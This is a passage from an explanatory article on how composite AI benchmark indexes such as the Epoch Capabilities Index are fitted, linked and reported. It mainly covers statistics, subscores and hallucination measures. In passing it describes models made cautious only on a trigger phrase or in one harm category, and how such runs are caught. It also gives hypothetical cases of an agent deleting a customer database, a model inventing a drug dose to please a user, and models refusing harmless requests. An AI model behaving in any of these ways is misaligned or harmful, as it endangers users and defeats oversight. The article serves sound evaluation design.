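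Late's position also depends on the slope assumed for the new test. If that slope were 0.2, Late would be at 131 instead of 140. The four scores in the table can't determine which slope is right, but scores from a second model that took both tests could. If that model scored 80% on the old test, a slope of 0.1 would predict 10% on the new one, and a slope of 0.2 would predict about 5%. The models that take both tests therefore need to differ in capability.

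### Fitting all models and benchmarks together

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applied this to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. It excluded models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, so that the remaining models would link the benchmarks to one another. It then estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimizing the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. The fit did not use release dates or computing power.

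The benchmark scores don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. As with Elo ratings, adding the same number to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction. Doubling them all and halving the slopes doesn't either, so the builder has to choose two reference values. The original paper gave WinoGrande, an old benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between those models. Because the zero point is arbitrary, a model at 160 isn't twice as capable as one at 80.

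On 4 November 2026, Epoch AI changed the fitting method, according to *Alexander Barry*, its page on the researcher who leads work on the index. The new Bayesian model produces a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope instead of a single best fit. The index reports the average of each AI model's capability range. It includes 41 benchmarks, according to an Epoch AI overview.

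### Why a score of 98% pins capability down poorly

Late's expected score on the old test was 98%. At that level, a small change in the score means a large change in estimated capability. With a slope of 0.1, going from 97% to 99% takes 11 points of capability, while going from 59% to 61% takes less than one. The standard error of capability is that of the logit from the previous section, divided by the slope:

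SE(C) = 1 / (α√(np(1 − p)))

| Score on 200 questions (slope 0.1) | Standard error of capability |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1.4 points |
| 90% | 2.4 points |
| 98% | 5.1 points |
| 99% | 7.1 points |

A test on which Late scores 98% would need about 2,450 questions to measure it as precisely as a 200-question test on which it scores 60%. Adding the old test to the new one would reduce the standard error of Late's score only from 1.44 to 1.39 points.

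Wrong answer keys make the problem worse. If 2% of the keys were wrong, as in the earlier Knowledge example, the formula would place any model that always answered correctly 39 points above the test, however capable the model was.

The old test is still needed to place Early and to link the two tests. Epoch AI explained in comments on its announcement, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, that it keeps old benchmarks such as MMLU and HellaSwag, which extend the series backwards.

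Difficulty estimates are also less precise at the bottom of the curve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* says that it probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them. These estimates will improve once some models reach the steep middle of the curve.

Epoch AI's current version estimates each benchmark's noise from the scores instead of the number of questions. It assumes that the noise shrinks near 0% and 100%, but the curve relating ability to score flattens faster. A score of 98% therefore still gives an ability estimate about 3.5 times less precise than a score of 60% does.

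### Missing scores

Only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores (19%) were available for the original fit, which leaves out the missing ones.

An ordinary average has no good way to do this. Averaging the available scores in the invented case gives 50 for Early, 55 for Middle and 60 for Late. If Middle's developer withheld its score on the new test, Middle's average would rise to 90 and put it first. On the linked scale, Middle would stay at 122, because the formula compares its 90% with the difficulty of the old test. (Here, withholding the score would also remove the only link between the tests. A real index has other models to supply it.)

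Another common way to handle missing scores is to fill in the benchmark's average, but this treats a model that skipped a test as an average one. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, tested this on developers' published scores for 354 model configurations and 148 benchmarks, a table that was 90% empty. They hid groups of related benchmarks and checked how well rankings based on the rest matched the hidden results. Filling the gaps and ranking models along the main axis of variation gave an average rank correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.78 for a similar method that used only the observed scores.

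Ignoring missing scores is safe when the reason they are missing is unrelated to how well the model did for its level, for example when a test didn't exist yet, but not when developers hide disappointing results. Suppose a developer runs eight equally informative tests, each of which typically misplaces a model by 5 points of capability, and publishes only the best four. The model's estimated capability will be about 3.6 points too high on average, which is nearly as large as the 4 points that separated the first and third models on the index in September 2026.

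Epoch AI accepts that developers may report their scores selectively, but says it also runs its own evaluations and collects results from independent leaderboards, which publish weak results as well as strong ones. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used scores from Epoch AI's public collection and recorded who had reported them. Epoch AI's own evaluations supplied 23% of the scores, independent leaderboards 34% and developers 26%, while the rest had no clear source. But developers supplied 40% of the scores on the ten benchmarks that Zhu used to link older and newer models, so independent results offer less protection against selective reporting there.

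### Taking the best score

A model can also have several scores on the same benchmark, for example at different levels of reasoning effort. The original paper used the highest score. The index used to score these configurations separately but now takes each model's best result across all settings, according to Aigazine's *Epoch AI Updates Capability Index with Stronger Benchmarking Method*.

Using a model's best result makes sense if the index is meant to show what the model can do at its best, but it also rewards luck, just as submitting the best of several private variants does. If a model's true score is 50% at each of five settings, the best of five independent results on 200 questions will average about 54%, which adds 1.6 points of capability at a slope of 0.1. A model tested at only one setting gets no such increase, so the rule favours models that people test often.

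### How far the index is saturation-proof

Epoch AI called the index "saturation-proof" when announcing it. The claim holds when individual benchmarks saturate, because a harder test can replace one that models have maxed out without breaking the series, as long as enough models have taken both.

The link between old and new tests doesn't hold if models saturate the hardest tests before new ones arrive. Epoch AI currently includes a model in its index only if at least four of the model's normalised scores lie between 10% and 90%, so a model that scored above 90% on all but three of its benchmarks would get no index value. Epoch AI therefore has to keep finding harder tests, as the builder of an ordinary composite does.

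So far, the supply of tests seems to have kept up with the best models. Zhu found that capability estimates were most precise for these models, having expected the opposite. On Zhu's scale, the median standard error fell from 0.187 for the weakest fifth of models to 0.084 for the strongest fifth, because people test leading models on more benchmarks. Epoch AI also says its coverage of smaller models is patchier.

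A more basic limit is that the formula gives each model a single capability value. In the invented example, A, B and C scored 97, 96 and 99 on the old Knowledge test, and 45, 52 and 40 on the harder one. If both tests have a slope of 0.1, the new test is 37 points harder judging by A's scores, 31 by B's and 50 by C's. A joint fit would give a value in between and treat the disagreement as noise. Some of it is noise, especially so close to the ceiling. But if the new test also measures a different kind of knowledge, more questions won't make the three estimates agree.

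*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that one number can't fully describe a model, but assumes it can because that is the simplest assumption to try. This assumption is less of a problem for capability tests, which share a strong common factor, than it would be for safety tests. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the fitted curves explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores, but those same scores had been used to fit the curves. Some errors were systematic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests image understanding.

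Similar differences appear at the top of the index. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164, but on Epoch AI's separate software engineering index, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) estimates four capabilities for each model instead of one.

### What the intervals mean

An Epoch AI table from September 2026 puts o3 at 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5, and the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6, with a 90% interval from 142.6 to 147.3. The overlap between the intervals doesn't show that the models are tied. Both estimates depend on the same benchmark difficulties, so some of their errors cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. The Bayesian version produces thousands of plausible sets of values, so the builder can compare the models directly by counting how often one is ahead of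 the other.

The two reference models have no interval because Epoch AI fixes them at 130 and 150 in every set of values. Their capabilities are as uncertain as those of other models, but that uncertainty is included in the other models' intervals. For example, if the gap between the reference models were 5% larger than estimated, a model at 166 should be at about 164.3.

The meaning of an interval also depends on how it was calculated. The error bars in the original paper showed how far a value could move before the fit became 5% worse, so they didn't give the probability of containing the true value. The current intervals contain the true value with 90% probability, but only if the model's assumptions are right. They don't account for hidden scores, test questions that leaked into training data, or a second dimension of capability.

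Distances on the scale call for more caution than ranks. According to Epoch AI, a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes that any such scale measures capability in equal units. The equal spacing comes from the choice of a logistic curve. A builder could stretch the upper half of the scale, adjust the curves to match, and predict exactly the same test scores.

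The best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. When Epoch AI launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long people need for it) that a model can complete at a given success rate. If that relationship still holds, the time horizon is doubling about every four months, so the same progress is linear on the ECI and exponential when measured by time horizon.

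Claims that progress has sped up also depend on the spacing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that the pace of progress nearly doubled around April 2024. But in the paper's simulations without any acceleration, the same detection method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. The paper recommends using the method only to flag cases for further study.

### Two other ways to link benchmarks

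The original ECI method has a flaw that its creators acknowledge. If someone splits a benchmark into two similar halves, it gets about twice the weight, just as a duplicated module does in an average. Lin and Lin try to correct this. They fit a similar curve to each benchmark and then reduce the weight of benchmarks whose written descriptions resemble one another. Benchmark i gets a weight proportional to 1/ρᵢ, where

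ρᵢ = Σⱼ exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2h²)

The distance dᵢⱼ measures how different the descriptions of benchmarks i and j are, and h sets how close two descriptions must be to count as neighbours. The sum includes the benchmark itself, so five identical entries far from any others each have ρ = 5, and each gets a fifth of the weight a single entry would have had.

To test the method, Lin and Lin added four copies of one benchmark at a time and recalculated the ranking. Models moved by an average of 1.95 places with equal weights and 0.63 with the new weights. When only a quarter of the models with a score on the original also had scores on the copies, the new weights lost their advantage, because a model with a score on the original alone got only a fifth of the intended weight for it. The average shift was 0.76 places with the new weights and 0.68 with equal weights. Calculating the weights separately for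 each model, from the benchmarks it had taken, reduced the shift to 0.15.

Similar descriptions don't prove that two benchmarks measure the same thing. The new weights didn't predict hidden results better than equal weights did. The benefit of the new weights is stability when a collection contains near-duplicates.

The ECI fits all benchmarks together, so a new benchmark with few scores can slightly shift the whole scale. Zhu instead links generations of benchmarks by first fitting ten anchor benchmarks alone, then holding their curves fixed while placing the other 54. An anchor needs at least ten scores on each side of 1 July 2024 and has to separate newer models reasonably well. New benchmarks can't change the link between old and new models, but any defect in an anchor affects the whole scale.

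| Source | Models | Benchmarks | Share of possible scores available | How it links the benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 179 | 38 | 19% | All at once |
| Lin and Lin | 354 | 148 | 10% | All at once, with less weight on similar ones |
| Zhu | 782 | 64 | 8% | Ten anchors first, then the rest |

Zhu's audit found signs of such defects. Six of the nine anchors it could test behaved differently for models from different release years, even after a correction for ceiling effects. Leaked questions could explain this, although models from different years also differ in other ways. Leaving out all six hardly changed the ranking; the new one correlated at 0.998 with the original.

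The distances between models were less stable. Zhu used the scale to estimate how fast the price of a given level of AI capability had fallen. When the capability estimates were treated as exact, prices fell by 59% a year with all ten anchors and by 32% without the six. The method Zhu had chosen in advance, which allows for error in the capability estimates, gave falls of 40% and 29%, a difference that could be due to chance. A buyer who only needs to rank models could use either scale, but someone measuring progress would get a different estimate from each.

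### Predicting results outside the index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* checked its scale against time horizons, which it hadn't used in the fit. It estimated the relationship from about 60% of the models with known horizons and kept the rest for validation. Capability predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit. GPQA Diamond alone reached 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62.

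That is encouraging, but two measures can agree just because both rise over time, as capability tests generally do. Zhu's capability scale has a correlation of 0.88 with release date. Its correlation with the ECI is 0.93, but the two measures draw on the same collection of scores, and Zhu notes that almost any competent measure would pass such checks.

Lin and Lin's hidden benchmarks are a harder test. Using the full collection of benchmarks instead of a selected ten raised the average rank correlation with hidden results from 0.80 to 0.84 among models with at least three scores on those ten, and from 0.77 to 0.80 in a broader group of models. The gain shrank and was no longer statistically significant after Lin and Lin removed 38 benchmarks whose scores came from conflicting test conditions.

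A plain average of standardised scores did almost as well on the full collection, with 0.83 and 0.77. A method that fitted a straight line to each benchmark instead of a curve reached 0.85 and 0.82. A builder who only wants to rank current models may therefore gain little from fitting curves. Curves are more useful for comparing models over long periods, when older and newer models have few tests in common.

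Zhu also compared the general scale with abilities estimated from individual questions on five benchmarks. The median rank correlation was 0.73, but the correlation on chess puzzles was only 0.10.

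## Reporting the profile beside the total

A total can be a correct average and still be a poor guide to the scores that went into it. Chess puzzles are an extreme case, since the general scale barely predicted scores on them. A builder can publish each model's profile of separate scores beside the total, but each of those scores is less reliable than the total because it rests on fewer questions.

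### How a total conceals a failure

Model A's plain average of 73.75, the highest in the invented example, gives no hint of its 30 on Honesty under pressure. A reader who knows only the total and the weights can at least work out how bad the weakest module could be. If every other module had a perfect score, a module with weight w would have the score

s = (C − 100(1 − w)) / w

With four equally weighted modules, a model can score 0 on one and still total 75. Only a total above 87.5 guarantees that every module is above 50. The non-hallucination rate has a weight of 5% in the Intelligence Index, so a model with a total of 95 could have a rate of 0.

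A good module score can likewise hide a bad category score. Suppose a refusal test has 100 harmful requests in each of ten hazard categories. One model refuses 99% of the requests in nine categories, but only 60% of those about biological weapons. Its overall rate of 95.1% puts it just ahead of a model that refuses 95% in every category, even though it is much less likely to refuse someone who wants help with a biological weapon.

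Fonseca Rivera and colleagues showed that an overall score can move very little when behaviour changes in one category. They instructed models to be as cautious as possible, either on every request in a part of HarmBench or only on some of them. Caution on every request raised the models' estimated refusal ability by a median of 1.69 units. Caution only in a model's weakest harm category, or only when a trigger phrase appeared, raised it by 0.24 to 0.35. The pattern of answers was more informative, because a model that refuses requests most models comply with, but complies with requests most models refuse, fits its estimated ability badly. A test for such misfits caught 90% of the single-category runs, but it also flagged 10% of ordinary models.

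A pass rate also counts severe and minor failures equally. Suppose agents P and Q each carry out 1,000 office tasks. P leaves 30 unfinished. Q leaves 19 unfinished and deletes a customer database during another. Q has the higher pass rate, 98% against 97%. But if an unfinished task costs $10 and a lost database costs $100,000, P's failures cost $300 and Q's cost $100,190. One deletion in 1,000 tasks is weak evidence about how often Q deletes databases. The 95% interval for the rate runs from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180, so any average that included the cost would be very noisy. It is better to report the number of severe failures separately and describe each one.

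A total can stay the same when a gain on one measure offsets a loss on another. Suppose half the requests in a test are harmful and half are harmless. A model refuses 60% of the harmful requests and answers 98% of the harmless ones. After an update, it refuses 98% of the harmful requests and answers 60% of the harmless ones. It handles 79% of requests correctly both times, although its main fault has changed from answering harmful requests to refusing harmless ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites research that found similar trade-offs, in which improving privacy reduced fairness and improving safety reduced accuracy.

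### Profiles of real models

On 2 November 2026, Mistral Large 4 had a total of 26.0 on the Intelligence Index. Raschka uses the published results to calculate category scores of 40.6 for Knowledge Work, 18.9 for Coding, 13.0 for Science and 31.7 for General. Their average is close to the total, but each category score differs from the total by more than five points. A company that wants a model for long business documents and a laboratory that wants one for research workflows would therefore expect quite different results, which the total doesn't show.

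However, the four scores alone don't show that Mistral Large 4 is bad at science. The Science tests may be harder than the others, in which case every model would score lower on them. The Knowledge Work score also depends heavily on the formula used to convert AA-Briefcase's Elo ratings. A reader needs other models' scores in the same categories to distinguish the model's weaknesses from the difficulty of the tests.

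AA-Omniscience, the test of factual recall in the Intelligence Index, shows more clearly what a second number can add. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, asked models 6,000 questions and told them to answer only if they were confident. If c answers are correct, p partly correct and i incorrect, and the model abstains a times, then

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

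net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right. The table gives results from the test's launch in November 2025. Some of its figures, including all those for wrong answers, are derived from the published ones.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
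| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 31 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39 | about 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22 | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49 | about −10 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy, but GPT-5 gave about ten more wrong answers per 100 questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku gave less than half as many correct answers as either, but also the fewest wrong answers of the four. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models like it may suit systems that pass unanswered questions to a search tool. The Intelligence Index of the time didn't predict these differences. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on it but hallucinated often, while the older Llama 3.1 405B had one of the better net scores.

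The net score is also a composite and can hide the same kind of thing. A model that gets half the questions right and half wrong has a net score of 0, and so does one that answers nothing. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that always abstained would have come fourth out of 36. Counting accuracy and non-hallucination separately, as the Intelligence Index does, doesn't remove the problem. A model that answered nothing would earn 5 of the 15 points that the two modules offer, all for never hallucinating, while GPT-5, with its launch results, would earn 4.85.

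### Choosing a format

The way a builder presents a profile affects which scores look weak. The table shows B's profile in three formats.

| Format (invented example) | Knowledge | Coding | Long tasks | Honesty under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's score | 96 | 66 | 58 | 70 |
| Difference from B's own average | +23.5 | −6.5 | −14.5 | −2.5 |
| Difference from the average of A, B and C | −1.3 | −5.3 | −5.3 | +11.3 |

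Among B's own scores, knowledge is its great strength and honesty is slightly below average, but honesty is B's only strength compared with the other models. The comparison with other models is more useful to a buyer because it isn't affected by how hard each test is, though it changes whenever the set of models does.

School psychologists have the same difficulty. *How Are Subscores Reported*, a book chapter on score reports, describes Daisy, a ten-year-old whose parents worried that she was behind in reading. She scored very well in reading and vocabulary, but one of the assessments compared her subscores with one another instead of with those of other children. On such a scale, any child whose scores aren't all equal has some below her own average, however good they are.

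Radar charts plot each module along a spoke and join the points. Readers tend to compare the areas of the resulting shapes, but these depend on the order of the spokes. If the spokes follow the order of the table, B's shape is slightly larger than A's. If Long tasks and Honesty under pressure swap places, A's shape becomes larger by almost 4%. A plain table or a row of bars avoids this and leaves room for error margins.

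### The four-axis version of the Epoch index

Sometimes a single scale can't order test-takers correctly on every benchmark. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA's science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. The ECI's curves give a more capable test-taker a higher expected score on every benchmark. Wherever the index places the average person relative to those models, it therefore predicts the wrong order on at least one of the two tests.

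The four-axis Bayesian version of the index, from 2026, addresses this by giving each model four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄. It does the same for several levels of human expertise, from average people to committees of experts. The expected score on a benchmark is

g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d

Here g is the score from guessing, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a₁ to a₄ measure how much the benchmark draws on each ability. The statistical fit determines a₁ to a₄ for each benchmark. The researchers then named each axis based on the benchmarks that depend mostly on it. The four axes are fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks), and legacy question answering (older tests).

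The profile shows that whether AI has overtaken people depends on the axis. In late August 2026, the best models were probably above every human group on scientific knowledge, about level with a skilled generalist on agentic capabilities, and below experts on fluid intelligence. A model with four axes also predicted held-out benchmark scores far better than a model with one, by about 1,000 points (±33) on a measure of predictive fit.

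These gains depended on extra assumptions. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, about six per test-taker, which is very little for estimating four abilities. At first, repeated runs of the fit found different axes. The researchers got the runs to agree on the axes by requiring experts to be at least as good as generalists on every axis, and by assuming that a new model in a family probably improves on the previous one. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The best models had passed the average person on fluid intelligence in the other six runs, but not in these four.

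The human lead on legacy question answering is probably an artefact, because nobody had run that axis's main tests on recent models. A reader who saw only the four numbers couldn't tell that this one was based on so little evidence.

### Matching profiles to jobs

A profile is most useful if a builder can combine it with a description of the work. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, tried this with six models and 410 employees. They used language models to rate how much each of about 19,500 test questions demanded of capabilities such as planning, language and memory. They then estimated eight capabilities for each model from these ratings and the models' results. The employees chose their most important work activities and divided 100 points among the capabilities each activity needed. The researchers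 calculated a model's suitability for an activity as a geometric mean of its capabilities, weighted by those points.

The profiles added almost nothing to a total for choosing the best model. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on all 18 activities and Gemini 3 Flash came second. Planning, memory and language had heavy weights in nearly every activity, so the same models did well everywhere. The main exceptions were social activities such as building rapport, where GPT-4o mini moved up to first among the four weaker models. A buyer limited to those four would have learned this from the profiles but not from an overall score.

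The profiles also suggested where the leading models' advantage came from. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 on planning actions, against 2.37 for the next model, while the six models differed much less in language and factual memory. On average, they scored lowest on object permanence, the ability to keep track of things that are out of view. Comparing capabilities is less reliable than comparing models, however. Each capability's demand levels run from 0 to 5, but Prunty and colleagues don't assume that level 4 in one is as hard as level 4 in another, so a lower score may partly reflect a stricter scale.

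Nobody has yet checked the suitability scores against how well the models do these jobs. Prunty and colleagues present them as a way to decide what to try first, not as the probability that a model will succeed.

### Noise, chance lows and selective quotation

Dividing a test into categories makes each category score noisier than the total. Suppose a 200-question module has ten categories of 20 questions each, and a model's true pass rate is 80% in all of them. On average, the lowest category score will be about 66% and the highest about 93%. A reader will see a strength and a weakness that don't exist, and a developer may spend months trying to fix the weakness.

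*An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores* (Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman, 2011) showed this with a test for future primary school teachers. The mathematics and science questions were divided into three similar short tests, each with ten questions per subject. On one short test, 6,035 people scored in roughly the bottom quarter for science, and a school might have given them extra lessons. On the other two, 34% and 49% of them scored above that level. Another 373 people looked clearly better at science than at mathematics, but only about half of them had a higher score in science on the other short tests.

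Reporting more scores also gives developers more results to choose from. If five models are equally good and a leaderboard lists ten independent categories, each model has an 89% chance of coming first in at least one. Its developer can then truthfully advertise a first place that is due to chance.

Accurate numbers can still mislead when quoted alone. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), three models each ranked first on a different measure of the same questions: Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score (54), Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy (68%), and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate (4%). On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard in September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate (1%), but this small model was not among the leaders on accuracy or net score. A model can achieve such a low rate by rarely answering. A benchmark's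 builder can make selective quotation harder by always publishing paired measures together and fixing the list of categories before testing.

### Haberman's test

Test makers call the score on one part of a test a subscore, and they have a rule for deciding which subscores in a profile are worth reporting. In *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, Haberman (2008) proposed that a subscore has added value if it estimates the true subscore more accurately than the total score does. The true subscore is the score a test-taker would get with unlimited questions of that kind.

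A total can predict a person's next subscore better than their current subscore does, because the total rests on more questions. On the ten-question tests for teachers, science scores on one test correlated at 0.42 with science scores on another. Total scores on one, with 20 questions, correlated at 0.50 with science scores on the other. The total was therefore the better predictor of a person's next science score.

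The comparison uses a measure called the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE). It is the share of the squared error that disappears when an analyst uses a score to estimate each test-taker's true subscore, instead of giving everyone the average. For the two candidates it comes to

PRMSE(subscore) = rₛ

PRMSE(total) = ρ² × rₓ

where rₛ and rₓ are the reliabilities of the subscore and the total, and ρ is the correlation between the true subscore and the true total. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between test-takers instead of noise. A builder should report the subscore only if rₛ is greater than ρ² × rₓ.

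On an invented leaderboard of AI models, the models' true scores in one category have a standard deviation of 15 points around a mean of about 80%. With 20 questions, noise adds a variance of about 80 to the true variance of 225, so the category score's reliability is 225/305, or 0.74. The total score has a reliability of 0.95.

| Subscore (invented) | Correlation with the total, ρ | PRMSE of the subscore | PRMSE of the total | Report it? |
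|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding category, 20 questions | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.86 | No |
| Coding category, 200 questions | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.86 | Yes |
| Honesty category, 20 questions | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.24 | Yes |

The coding category needs at least 43 questions to pass. The honesty category passes with 20 because the total contains so little information about it.

Many subscores on educational tests add no value. Sinharay and colleagues describe a survey of 25 tests in which 16 had no subscore with added value, although several of those 16 reported subscores anyway. Simulations suggested that, to add value, a subscore needs roughly 20 questions and a correlation with the other subscores below about 0.85 after correction for noise. On the full test for teachers, which had 30 questions per subject, only mathematics passed (0.85 against 0.76), while science, for example, failed (0.72 against 0.79).

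Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, offer a shortcut that a builder can use to check a proposed subscore:

value added ratio = 1.15 + 0.51r₁ − 0.67r₂

Here r₁ is the subscore's reliability and r₂ is its correlation with the rest of the test, again corrected for noise. A ratio above 1 means the subscore is worth reporting. On an exam for doctors in training, one subscore had a reliability of 0.86 and a correlation of 0.41, for a ratio of 1.3. Another had a reliability of 0.59 and a correlation of 0.82, for a ratio of 0.9.

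A category's reliability depends on which models the builder includes. In the invented leaderboard, the coding category with 200 questions has a reliability of 0.97. Among five leading models whose true scores have a standard deviation of only 2 points, the same questions have a reliability of about 0.33. A category can therefore be worth reporting on a leaderboard of all models even if the differences in its scores among the best ones are mostly noise.

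With few models, the estimates used in the test are uncertain too. Sinharay (2019), in *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing*, showed how to apply statistical tests to the comparison. *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) again notes that Haberman's method doesn't account for sampling variability. The invented example has only three models, far too few to apply the method.

A subscore that narrowly fails can still be combined with the total. Sinharay and colleagues recommend considering a weighted average of the two, which is often more accurate than either alone. In their example, an imaginary candidate scored 12 out of 30 in mathematics, where the average was 19.4, but had a nearly average total. Her mathematics score alone gives an estimate of 13.1, her total alone gives 18.3, and the weighted average gives 14.4.

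This method is risky for safety modules because they are meant to find unexpectedly low scores, and the method moves such scores towards the level suggested by the model's other results. Haberman's test has a related limit because it measures average accuracy over all test-takers. A count of rare, severe failures would usually fail it, since most models would have none and much of the difference among the rest would be due to chance. A builder should use the test to choose between ordinary categories and report severe failures whatever the result.

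### A reporting template

The template below applies these rules to the invented example. The ranges are 95% intervals for 200 independent questions per module, calculated with Wilson's method, which keeps them between 0 and 100.

Composite version 1.0, models tested on 1 December 2026. Weights: Knowledge 25%, Coding 25%, Long tasks 25%, Honesty under pressure 25%.

| Result (invented) | A | B | C |
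|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 73.75 (±2.5) | 72.5 (±2.9) | 71.75 (±2.9) |
| Knowledge (near its ceiling) | 97 (94–99) | 96 (92–98) | 99 (96–100) |
| Coding | 88 (83–92) | 66 (59–72) | 60 (53–67) |
| Long tasks | 80 (74–85) | 58 (51–65) | 52 (45–59) |
| Honesty under pressure | 30 (24–37) | 70 (63–76) | 76 (70–81) |
| Lowest module | Honesty under pressure | Long tasks | Long tasks |
| Gate: at least 50 on Honesty | Failed | Passed | Passed |
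| Rank among models that passed | None | 1 | 2 |

A keeps its total even though it fails the gate, so readers who don't care about honesty under pressure can still use the result. They can also see that B's lead over C is only 0.75 points, well within the margins. The builder should add one line on how much the outcome depends on the weights. Without the gate, A would lose first place to B if the weight on Honesty under pressure were above 27.3%.

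The template has no scores for topics within a module. If the builder split Honesty under pressure into ten topics, each would have only 20 questions, and three models are too few to show whether the topic scores are more than noise. A severe failure, such as a model inventing a drug dose to please the user, would still get its own line with the number of cases and a link to the transcripts.
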